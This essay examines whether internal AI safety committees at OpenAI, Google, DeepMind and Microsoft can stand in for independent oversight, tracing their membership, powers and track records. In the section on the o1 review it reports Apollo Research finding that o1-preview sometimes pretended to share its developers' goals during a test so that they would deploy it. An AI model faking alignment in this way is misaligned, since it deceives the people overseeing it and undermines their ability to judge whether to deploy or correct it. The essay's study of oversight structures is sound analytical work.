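# Claims that internal safety committees make independent AI oversight unnecessary

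## What the claim says and how an internal body's independence is judged

In May 2024 two former OpenAI directors argued in *The Economist* that AI firms must not govern themselves. Four days later two serving directors replied in the same magazine. They pointed to safety measures that included a committee OpenAI's board had formed that week.

Companies that develop the most capable AI models do much of their own safety testing and decide for themselves when a model is fit for release. Several have set up internal oversight bodies to review these decisions, such as committees of directors, councils of executives or teams of staff. Legislators, researchers and former employees have asked for independent oversight too, meaning review by people the developer does not employ, direct or remove, and who can report to someone other than the developer.

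The word "independent" is ambiguous. The two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, said their old board had a duty to "provide independent oversight", as quoted in the Reuters report *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024). A board is part of the company it directs, so its oversight is internal under the definition above. Toner and McCauley presumably meant independence from Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom that board had dismissed in November 2023.

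### Substitution and complement

When a company responds to a call for outside checks by pointing to its internal safety committee, it could be making either of two claims. The substitution claim is that internal bodies are a sufficient check, so outside oversight is unnecessary. The complement claim is only that internal bodies are a useful check alongside outside ones.

Developers seldom make the substitution claim outright, and the reply in *The Economist* is fairly typical of what they do instead. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reports that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers assured readers the board was "taking commensurate steps to ensure safety and security". They also wrote that OpenAI supports "effective regulation of artificial general intelligence", the field's term for AI that matches people across most intellectual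 work. The reply implies the substitution claim at most, in that a reader might conclude from it that the matter was in hand. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company gave a similar answer the following week to an open letter from AI company employees, citing an anonymous hotline and the same committee.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes a stronger version of the claim: OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued that self-regulation, or waiting for Congress, was the best way forward, most prominently when they opposed a California safety bill. This comes closer to saying that internal oversight can replace outside oversight, though a company can oppose one state's bill and still let outsiders inspect its models. By November 2026, Altman himself was treating outside review as a complement to internal work.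 NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted him calling an outside opinion on safety work "increasingly important and valuable".

Most of the evidence a company can offer bears only on the complement claim, not on the substitution claim. Suppose a committee reviews ten models, each with one serious flaw, and catches eight of the flaws. That is good evidence that the committee is worth having, but it is not evidence about the other two flaws, which will not appear in the company's records because nobody inside noticed them. If an outside reviewer would have caught even one of those two, the substitution claim is false.

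To support the claim that internal committees can replace independent oversight, someone would have to show that outsiders with comparable access to the same models find nothing important that insiders missed. Apart from waiting for accidents, the only way to gather that evidence is to run the independent review whose need is in dispute. Such reviews have produced a little evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. This is the right kind of evidence, but it doesn't show whether the developers' own staff would have found the same problems in time.

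Brundage and his co-authors also give reasons why insiders may miss things. A developer's staff cannot foresee every way people will use a system or be harmed by it. They work under pressure to narrow a safety review or sign off early, and close-knit teams tend to suppress their own doubts. If that is right, adding a second internal committee helps less than it seems, because its members work in the same building under the same deadlines and will tend to miss the same flaws.

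An internal body's failure does not prove that an external one would have succeeded. Brundage and colleagues explain that outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to assess risk, while insiders have that access but also have conflicts of interest. They therefore present outside auditing as a complement to internal safety work and regulation, rather than a replacement for either.

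### Four kinds of internal body

A body's title is a poor guide to what it is. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, is an executive council made up of managers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews the published safety policies of twelve developers and identifies G42's board as the only dedicated risk committee at management level among them.

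It helps to ask of each body who picks its members and who receives its conclusions.

| Kind of body | Who usually appoints it | Whom it answers to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | The board of directors | The full board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| Executive council | The chief executive | The chief executive | G42's Frontier AI Governance Board |
| Staff advisory group | The chief executive or other leaders | Company leadership | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
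| Internal red team | Research or security managers | The same managers | Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team |

An internal red team consists of staff who attack their own company's models and safeguards to find failures. It seldom decides what to do about them. The other bodies weigh the findings, and they differ mainly in how close they are to the person who wants to launch. Real bodies do not always fit one row. The board committee that OpenAI (2024) announced had four directors, including Altman, and five heads of technical departments who worked under him.

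At a single company these bodies can form a chain. OpenAI's, as Caputo described it in October 2024, ran like this:

Preparedness team → Safety Advisory Group → chief executive and other leaders → board of directors

The Preparedness team tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and gives its results to the Safety Advisory Group. That group decides whether to escalate a case and may recommend safeguards. The company's leaders then decide what to do, and the board can veto their decision or order a different one. Caputo expected the new board committee to be at the top of this process. The order was much the same under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy. The advisory group recommends, leadership approves or rejects, and the board's committee oversees. By August 2026, the company was rewriting its safety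 rules again, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

In the arrangement Caputo examined, the chief executive chose the advisory group's members after consulting the board. If the testers saw a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors were supposed to act as a counterweight to the chief executive, but they learned about risks from people he had selected.

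### Six tests

A body can do well on some of these tests and badly on others, so calling the whole body "independent" or "not independent" usually leaves out those differences.

**Who sits on it.** People who gain from a launch are badly placed to judge it. A committee would pass this test if its members were a retired nuclear inspector, a hospital safety director and a computer scientist, and none of them worked for the company or owned shares in it. It would fail if its chair were the head of product, whose bonus depended on shipping by the end of the quarter. OpenAI's committee improved on this test in September 2024, when Altman gave up his seat (Fortune, 2024).

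Caputo's model for protecting members from removal is the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms and whom a president can dismiss only for cause. A safety council would pass this test if its members had fixed terms that only a board vote, on a finding of misconduct, could cut short. It would fail if the company could move its head to another department for objecting to a launch. Caputo found no removal protection in OpenAI's framework for either the advisory group or the Preparedness team. In October 2026, three safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the board committee and the advisory group a week after OpenAI had fired them. The reasons for the firings are in dispute. Their *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

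An internal body has real stopping power if its refusal is binding, for instance because the release system will not ship a model until the committee's chair has signed. It lacks that power if its refusal is only a memo that the chief executive can ignore. Stelling and colleagues rated OpenAI's advisory group the best of its kind among the twelve developers, yet the company's leaders could make decisions without its participation. OpenAI's board committee began with the power to make recommendations and gained the power to delay launches in the same September 2024 changes. When the body can step in also matters. A body that can block only public release cannot stop the company's own staff from using a dangerous model.

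**Access to information.** Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) points out that executives may tell these directors what they want to hear. He proposes an internal audit team that checks risk management and reports directly to the board. A committee passes this test of independence if its members can open the raw test results and call any engineer without asking permission, but fails if it gets only a short summary, written by the team that wants to launch, on the evening before the vote.

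An internal committee's independence depends partly on its staff and budget. Suppose one committee has eight engineers of its own and enough computing power, guaranteed for three years, to rerun any test it doubts. Another consists of three directors who meet every quarter, helped by one assistant on loan from the legal department. Both may have the same powers on paper, but only the first can find out whether the company's tests were any good. Caputo suggests setting aside money for safety teams that does not depend on the company's growth, so that members can oppose the chief executive without risking their livelihoods. Hired experts help only partly, because the company may be the one hiring them, as when OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would retain former cybersecurity officials to support its committee's work.

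**Whether outsiders can check its record.** A body passes if it publishes each decision with its reasons and lets an outside auditor compare the published version with the minutes. It fails if the public learns only that "our safety committee reviewed the model", with no date, vote or finding. Without a record they can check, outsiders have only the company's word on the other five tests, including the membership rules, the veto and the unfiltered data. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers had committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Their scores cover written commitments, and practice may be better or worse. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally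 verifiable behavior and results".

### Independent of management, but not of the company

Companies often describe their safety committees as independent because independent directors sit on them. An independent director is a board member who is not an employee or manager and has no tie considered to compromise their judgment. This provides real protection, but only against influence from the company's management.

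A retired judge who joins an AI developer's board is independent of management, since the chief executive cannot fire her and she can vote to fire him. But she has a legal duty to act in the company's interest, the company pays her fee, its shareholders can decline to re-elect her, and she has promised to keep its secrets. If a launch would be very good for the company but most of the risk would fall on people who have never dealt with it, she may well vote against it out of conscience. However, those people did not choose her and cannot hold her to account.

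Some critics object to AI companies making safety decisions alone. Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that when an organization's technology imposes significant risks on everyone, the public and the scientific community must have a part in deciding how to reduce them. He asked for an independent oversight organization. Directors free from the chief executive's influence would not meet that request, because the company would still be deciding alone.

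On paper, OpenAI's safety committee serves a charitable purpose rather than the investors. Since October 2025 it has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. Under the restructuring agreements, as the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes them, the nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The corporation must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and the committee can require it to reduce risks.

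Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, though. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, counted only two of the eleven without a seat there in November 2026: Christiano and Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who became the committee's chair in 2024. The other nine have to weigh the mission in one role and the investors' returns in the other. Christiano and Kolter do not have that conflict and are further from the business than an ordinary independent director would be, but they still help govern the organization whose safety decisions they review.

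## Internal review bodies at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI before May 2024

AI developers were setting up bodies to review their own work ten years before OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee. Much of what outsiders know about the early bodies comes from journalists with anonymous sources, or from witnesses in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company.

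### The ethics board at DeepMind

When Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology. The companies did not confirm this at the time, and the public learned of it through a leak to a trade news site. *Deep Mind* (2018), a repost of a Guardian article from January 2017, reports that senior people at DeepMind acknowledged the board existed and cited it as one of the ways the company was trying to lead on AI ethics, but the company refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or even whether it had officially met. The Guardian asked several times in three years and got one answer on the record.

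Wanting credit for having a board does not amount to claiming that the board makes outside oversight unnecessary. Still, outsiders could not tell whether this board actually operated or existed only as a clause in a contract.

The contract may have placed strong limits on Google. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, drew mostly on people who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the company. Its account of the contract came from a person familiar with the transaction. According to 9to5Google's summary, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement kept Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and it gave the ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build. The board's membership was still unknown,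 though all three of DeepMind's founders were rumored to be on it.

On paper, sole control of a technology is more power than almost any other internal body has had. But this power would begin only once DeepMind had built AGI, so the board could exist for decades without using it. The agreement also protected DeepMind from Google, but people ask for independent oversight because of a different worry. If the founders sat on the board, everyone outside the two companies would have been relying on them to judge their own work.

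### Google's internal reviews and its outside council

Google's own review system is better documented. It began in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's algorithms to analyze drone footage. The company published its AI Principles that June and created a Responsible Innovation team to apply them. Six months later Google described a three-level review structure. The team, which included social scientists, ethicists and legal experts, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave technical advice, and a council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases.

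By then Google had carried out more than 100 reviews. Most projects passed, but the company held back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the Responsible Innovation team sometimes blocked projects outright and that it stopped the release of AI image generators. The internal reviews therefore changed what Google released, which is good evidence for the complement claim.

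All of the reviewers worked for Google or its parent, though, and some of them were close to the business. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes the senior experts as having the authority to make launch decisions. One of the three reviews it covers in some detail concerned a research paper on a system that learned to produce speech in a new voice from much less data than before. The reviewers considered whether someone could use it to fake a particular person's voice, for example to get past a voice-based security check. They let the researchers publish, because arbitrary recordings from the internet were not good enough to train the system and listeners could still tell its output from real speech. But Google decided not to release code that would let users build such models from any recordings they supplied.

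Outsiders can follow that reasoning and disagree with it, which they could never do with the reasoning of DeepMind's board. But Google chose which three projects to describe from the hundreds it had reviewed by then.

Google had meanwhile promised to add an outside group, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to "complement" these internal processes. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the council on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. The more contentious appointments were Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

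The council was to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. Members would offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work" on matters such as facial recognition. Walker's announcement did not give them the right to see particular projects or the power to stop one.

Google's council never met. TIME reported that within a week one person had declined the invitation and another had become the target of a staff petition. More than 2,400 employees signed the petition against James, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it. The company said the group could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

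The council's members all had jobs elsewhere, but it did not meet the definition of independent oversight because Google chose them, set their agenda and could dismiss them all at any time. The council is also a poor example of outside oversight failing, since it collapsed over who was on it before it had reviewed anything.

The internal structure remained, as The Star noted in the title of its 2019 article *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around*. When a Vox journalist asked about the cancellation, a Google spokesperson directed her to the company's existing documents on AI ethics, according to her article, which gotcha! reposted. A reader could take that answer to imply that internal work can replace outside oversight. The journalist thought an outside panel should complement the internal work and increase accountability, and that this one was never set up to do so.

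In its progress update that summer, Google was franker than in its first statement. It admitted that it had not consulted enough on what expertise the council needed, what the council's role was or how the company would take its views into account. The last admission is the most telling, because Google had appointed eight advisers without settling what would happen to their advice. The update also described the council as something Google had "considered", although Walker had announced it as established and named the members.

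Throughout this period, Google's wording was consistent with the claim that internal review complements independent oversight, and the company never said that its internal reviews were enough. In practice, its senior executives continued to decide any case that might affect several products, according to Google's *AI Principles review process*, while outsiders took part through workshops and roundtables that Google arranged.

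Google's internal team, Responsible Innovation, was not secure either. It had blocked some of the company's products, but it depended on the company's managers for its existence. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reported that the company had moved the team into its compliance office, and called this a milestone in the maturity of its governance. Whatever the reasons, Google later split the team up.

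### The end of DeepMind's autonomy talks

DeepMind's managers had been negotiating with Google for more independence. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spinout and the kind of legal structure nonprofit groups use. Google had commercial reasons to refuse, because it saw AI as central to its future and DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019.

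Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. If the earlier reporting about the 2014 agreement was right, this was nearly the reverse of what DeepMind had wanted seven years before, which was a board that could keep its most dangerous technology out of Google's hands. A board of executives can still catch mistakes that a research team has missed, and Google DeepMind's current Responsibility and Safety Council makes recommendations on whether to develop or release a model. But such a board is a weak check on decisions that Google's leaders want to make.

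Both halves of this story rest on press accounts of private negotiations, and the texts of the agreements are not part of either account.

### Microsoft's Aether committee and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has an internal committee called Aether, short for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. It advises the company's leaders on the challenges and opportunities AI presents, but they are free to ignore its advice.

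Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor and built OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the Bing search engine. The two companies set up a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review AI systems before release. This was a more promising design than Aether because launches were supposed to wait for the board's approval and each company had an outsider examining its work, but both companies stood to gain from the launches.

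In the best-known episode in the joint board's history, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 quietly on Bing users in India in 2022, before the model's public release and without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* takes this account from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

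A month later Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, described the same episode in court. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, his suit accusing OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she cited the Indian deployment as an example of the company's shift from research to products. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the model did not present a huge risk, but that the precedent worried her. She said the company needed safety processes that it knew people were following reliably, because later models would be more powerful.

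In response, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. Her answer may have helped OpenAI with the jury, but it has no bearing on whether anyone consulted the board about India.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a second allegation about the same board in sworn video testimony at the trial. According to AI Directory, she said Altman had falsely told her that the legal team had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo similarly alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had wrongly told others that it did not need one.

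Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer thought a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but his point is sensible and close to Campbell's. If a company skips a review and nothing goes wrong, it has been lucky, and its staff have learned that the review is optional.

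On May 18, 2026, the jury decided for OpenAI because Musk had brought his claims too late, so the verdict does not settle whether the witnesses were right about the safety board.

If both cases happened as reported, a stronger veto would not have helped in either, because nobody submitted the model to the board. In India, a partner that already had the model went ahead without asking, and in Murati's account the chief executive told a colleague that the model was exempt. A rule letting the board decide which models it reviews might have helped, if backed by a release system that blocked each model until the board approved it. For a shared board, that system would have to bind both companies, since either could run the model.

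### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more power than any of these bodies. It controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, announcing that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead, but he returned as chief executive on November 22.

The former directors complained largely about how little they were told. Helen Toner testified in 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, said in a video deposition that she was at first cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure, which was supposed to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts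 that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. She also described resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behavior.

Some executives directly under Altman shared these doubts. Fortune (2025), citing an article by the journalist Karen Hao, reports that Murati told staff in 2023 she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, said he did not think Altman should have his finger on the button. The board therefore had sources other than the chief executive, but it had to rely on senior staff who were willing to speak to directors without his knowledge, which is not a reliable way for a board to find out about a product launch.

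After the dismissal, employees and investors pressed for Altman's return, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated the negotiations. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". When Altman came back, she and Toner left the board. Campbell told the court she had worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

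OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The review ran from December to the following March. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. KION reported that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not anticipated the instability that followed.

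OpenAI released its own summary of WilmerHale's report on Sam Altman's ouster but kept the report private, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). WilmerHale was an outside firm, but OpenAI was its client, and the client's summary alone is weak evidence for the most important finding, that safety was not the reason for the ouster.

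The finding could still be correct. A board can lose trust in a chief executive without having a particular dangerous product in mind, and the accounts of Toner's and McCauley's testimony are consistent with this. But trust and safety are harder to separate than they appear in the summary. The directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the company's models. If they could not believe him about other things, they could not be confident in what he told them about risks. McCauley also testified that she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher.

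WilmerHale's findings suggest that OpenAI's directors had real power and used it badly. They did not foresee the reaction, and perhaps they would have won if they had prepared their case, explained it to the staff and spoken to Microsoft beforehand. This is probably true in part, but the need for such preparation also shows that their power was limited. The bylaws let the directors dismiss the chief executive by a vote. They could not make employees stay or investors keep paying, and without either, OpenAI could have done little work of any kind, including safety work.

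Any internal body that tries to stop something the rest of the company badly wants would face that problem. It would be less severe over a single release, since delaying a model for a month is a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, and staff may well accept the delay. But a committee that a board creates from its own members, as OpenAI's board did in May 2024, gets its authority from that board and cannot count on more support than the board would have in a serious dispute.

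## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee from May to September 2024

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024. Earlier that month, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned. Together they had led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems more capable than people under human control. Leike accused the company of favoring "shiny products" over safety. According to a Bloomberg story in TechCentral, he also wrote that his team had been "struggling" for computing resources. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team after they left, less than ten days before it announced the committee. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Leike joined Anthropic, a rival developer, on the day of the announcement.

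OpenAI also faced criticism for its exit paperwork. TIME reports that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity if they criticized it. OpenAI said it had never enforced these terms and would remove them. Such terms make it harder for outsiders to judge an internal safety body, because former employees are one of their few sources on how it works.

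The new committee could make recommendations to OpenAI's full board but could not make decisions itself. It would first spend 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes. The board would then consider the results, and OpenAI would publish the recommendations it had adopted, as far as safety and security allowed. In the post announcing the committee, OpenAI also confirmed that it had begun training its next frontier model, its most capable yet, so the committee was formed too late to advise on whether to start that training.

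The Associated Press noted in *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024) that the post did not mention the resignations. In *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024), Axios interpreted the announcement as an attempt to reassure people. A source familiar with the company's thinking told Axios that OpenAI would address any valid criticism of its work.

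### Who sat on the committee and who chaired it

Eleven people served on the committee between May and September, counting two directors whom OpenAI added over the summer.

| Member | Position in 2024 | Worked for OpenAI? | Joined | Stayed after September 16? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair of OpenAI's board | No | May | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director; chief executive of Quora | No | May | Yes |
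| Nicole Seligman | Director; former general counsel of Sony | No | May | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Director; chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | May | No |
| Aleksander Madry | Head of Preparedness | Yes | May | No |
| Lilian Weng | Head of Safety Systems | Yes | May | No |
| John Schulman | Head of Alignment Science | Yes | May | No (left OpenAI in August) |
| Matt Knight | Head of Security | Yes | May | No |
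| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist | Yes | May | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Director; retired US Army general | No | June | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Director; professor at Carnegie Mellon University | No | August | Yes, as chair |

Several outlets reported that Altman led the committee. Morris wrote that Altman would "lead a new team". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) opened similarly, but added that three other directors would also lead it. In June, heise online's *Former head of NSA and ex-general joins the OpenAI Board of Directors* called him the chair.

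OpenAI's announcement does not support this. It said the committee was led by "Bret Taylor (Chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, and Sam Altman (CEO)". Only Taylor is listed as chair, and that is probably his title on the full board, just as "(CEO)" is Altman's title in the company. If so, OpenAI did not name a chair for the committee until it appointed Kolter in September.

Altman could have a lot of influence without being chair, because most of the other members worked for him. Bloomberg counted him as an employee, which means the committee started with six company staff and three outside directors. The Associated Press called it "filled with company insiders". SiliconANGLE wrote that it consisted entirely of insiders, which is true only if Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman count as insiders because they sat on OpenAI's board.

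The committee's announcement contained no voting rules, so the counts here assume that a simple majority could have advised the board to hold back a model. In May, the three outside directors would have needed at least two department heads to vote with them, in front of the chief executive the department heads worked for. In June, OpenAI (2024) added Nakasone to the committee, which gave the outside directors four of ten votes, two short of a majority. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in early August, and Kolter joined the committee that month. If the other four department heads were still serving, the outside directors then had five of ten votes, one short of a majority. In September, Altman, Taylor and the remaining department heads left the committee, and the four members who stayed were all outside directors.

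This arithmetic makes the May committee look a little worse than it was. The committee could only advise the full board, which made the decision, so an outside director who lost a committee vote could raise the matter again there.

### The 90-day review

Five of the nine people who began the review ran departments whose work it covered. Department heads know where the problems are, so involving them is a sensible way to improve procedures but a poor way to find out whether one of them is doing a bad job. OpenAI said it would also consult outside experts and named two: Rob Joyce, who was already advising the company on security, and John Carlin. Kolter, who became the committee's most technically qualified outside member, joined with less than three weeks left in the 90-day review.

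OpenAI published the results on September 16 in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). It said it was adopting recommendations in five areas: independent governance, security, transparency, work with outside organizations and a single framework for safety decisions. The company was adding staff to its round-the-clock security teams and tightening limits on which employees could see what. It was also considering a center where AI companies could share information about cyber threats. On transparency, it promised to "look for more ways" to explain its safety work and pointed to the system cards it already published, which describe each model's abilities and risks.

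After a three-month review of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's Safety and Security Committee recommended that it seek more independent testing. OpenAI also reported agreements with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes to work together on risks and standards. The committee would have had little reason to recommend outside testing if it believed its own review was sufficient, so the recommendation supports the claim that internal committees complement independent oversight and counts somewhat against the claim that they can replace it.

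However, the recommendation was weaker than what OpenAI had already promised. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) said that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often, and OpenAI's leaders or board could request an audit at any time. In September 2024, OpenAI said only that it would "explore more opportunities" for independent testing. The committee may have asked for something firmer that the board rejected, but outsiders could not know because OpenAI had committed to publishing only the recommendations it adopted.

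### The authority to delay a release

Under the September changes, the committee would oversee model launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, wrote that this expanded the committee's powers beyond "just making recommendations". heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* reported that the committee had 90 days to act, apparently through confusion between the new authority and the review that had just ended.

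OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", a phrase that most of the coverage left out. It could mean that either body can delay a release or that they have to do it together, and the committee's power depends on which is right. Suppose all four committee members want to hold a model back for a month, while most of the full board, including Altman, wants to launch on Tuesday. The release would be delayed only if the committee can act alone. Otherwise the launch would go ahead, and the committee would in effect have made another recommendation.

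Under the 2023 framework, which predates the committee, OpenAI's full board could already overrule the chief executive on a release. The September changes therefore gave directors substantial new power only if the committee could act without the board's agreement. In that case, four directors with no job at the company could stop a launch without first persuading the rest of the board.

OpenAI's 2023 framework did not explain how such a dispute would unfold. It included two example scenarios, one about a highly persuasive model and one about a model with dangerous hacking skills. In both, the company's leaders accept the Safety Advisory Group's advice and the board lets the decision stand.

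OpenAI also gave the committee a less noticed power, saying it would write a new safety framework with clear criteria for launching a model and that the committee would approve it. This might be more useful than a veto, because it is much easier to insist on a strict rule when no launch is pending than to enforce one the week before a product comes out, with the marketing finished and customers waiting. It is also a job that part-time directors can do well. But the company's staff would write the framework, so the value of the committee's approval would depend on whether its members were willing to send the text back.

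### The review of o1

OpenAI gave one example of the committee's work, saying the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for o1, a family of models trained to reason at length before answering.

The o1 system card, which OpenAI (2024) published on September 12, gives some idea of what the committee had to review. The Safety Advisory Group had rated the models "medium" risk overall, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. They were medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, so the o1 models had the highest rating permitted for release. A high rating in any category would have blocked the launch until the company reduced the risk.

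Outside tests of o1-preview gave reasons to question that rating. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, received an early version of the model on August 26 but o1-preview itself only on September 3, and its testing ended on September 9. It said that it could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' capabilities and that its results probably underestimated them. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that o1-preview sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals during a test so that they would deploy it. Apollo did not think the model could cause a catastrophe this way, but it recommended monitoring the model's reasoning in high-stakes uses.

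In OpenAI's own tests, a nearly final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of a set of hacking challenges written for high school students, and the final version solved 43.0%. On professional challenges, the score rose from 2.5% to 7.3%. The final version still solved none of the college-level challenges, and the low cybersecurity rating was probably right. But gains that large between two late versions of one model are a good reason to ask how much room for error the tests leave.

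The committee may have asked about all of this. OpenAI did not publish the committee's questions, its conclusions or the date of its review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review was thorough or a quick look through some slides. The date matters because OpenAI announced the new committee four days after it published the system card, and wrote that the committee "will become" independent. If the review came before o1's release, Altman and the remaining department heads were presumably still on the committee, which would have had only the power to recommend. The o1 review is therefore weak evidence about how the restructured committee would behave, and it does not show whether that committee would ever delay a launch.

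### The two versions on the six tests

The September committee's membership was clearly better than the May committee's. Nobody on it worked for OpenAI, so nobody was judging a product they had built or had to sell. Its members still had other jobs. When OpenAI appointed Kolter, it disclosed that he was chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup (OpenAI, 2024). AI developers are natural customers for such a company. A board should monitor this tie, though it is much smaller than the tie created by running OpenAI.

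The committee also gained the power to stop a launch, which it had lacked in May, though the limits of that power were unclear. Its members were better protected from removal only in that none of them now depended on Altman for their jobs, as five had in May. Neither announcement included fixed terms or any rule against removing a member for opposing a launch. The membership could also change easily, since Altman, Taylor and the remaining department heads all left in a single reorganization. That reorganization made the committee more independent, but a board that wanted a more agreeable committee could have used the same procedure.

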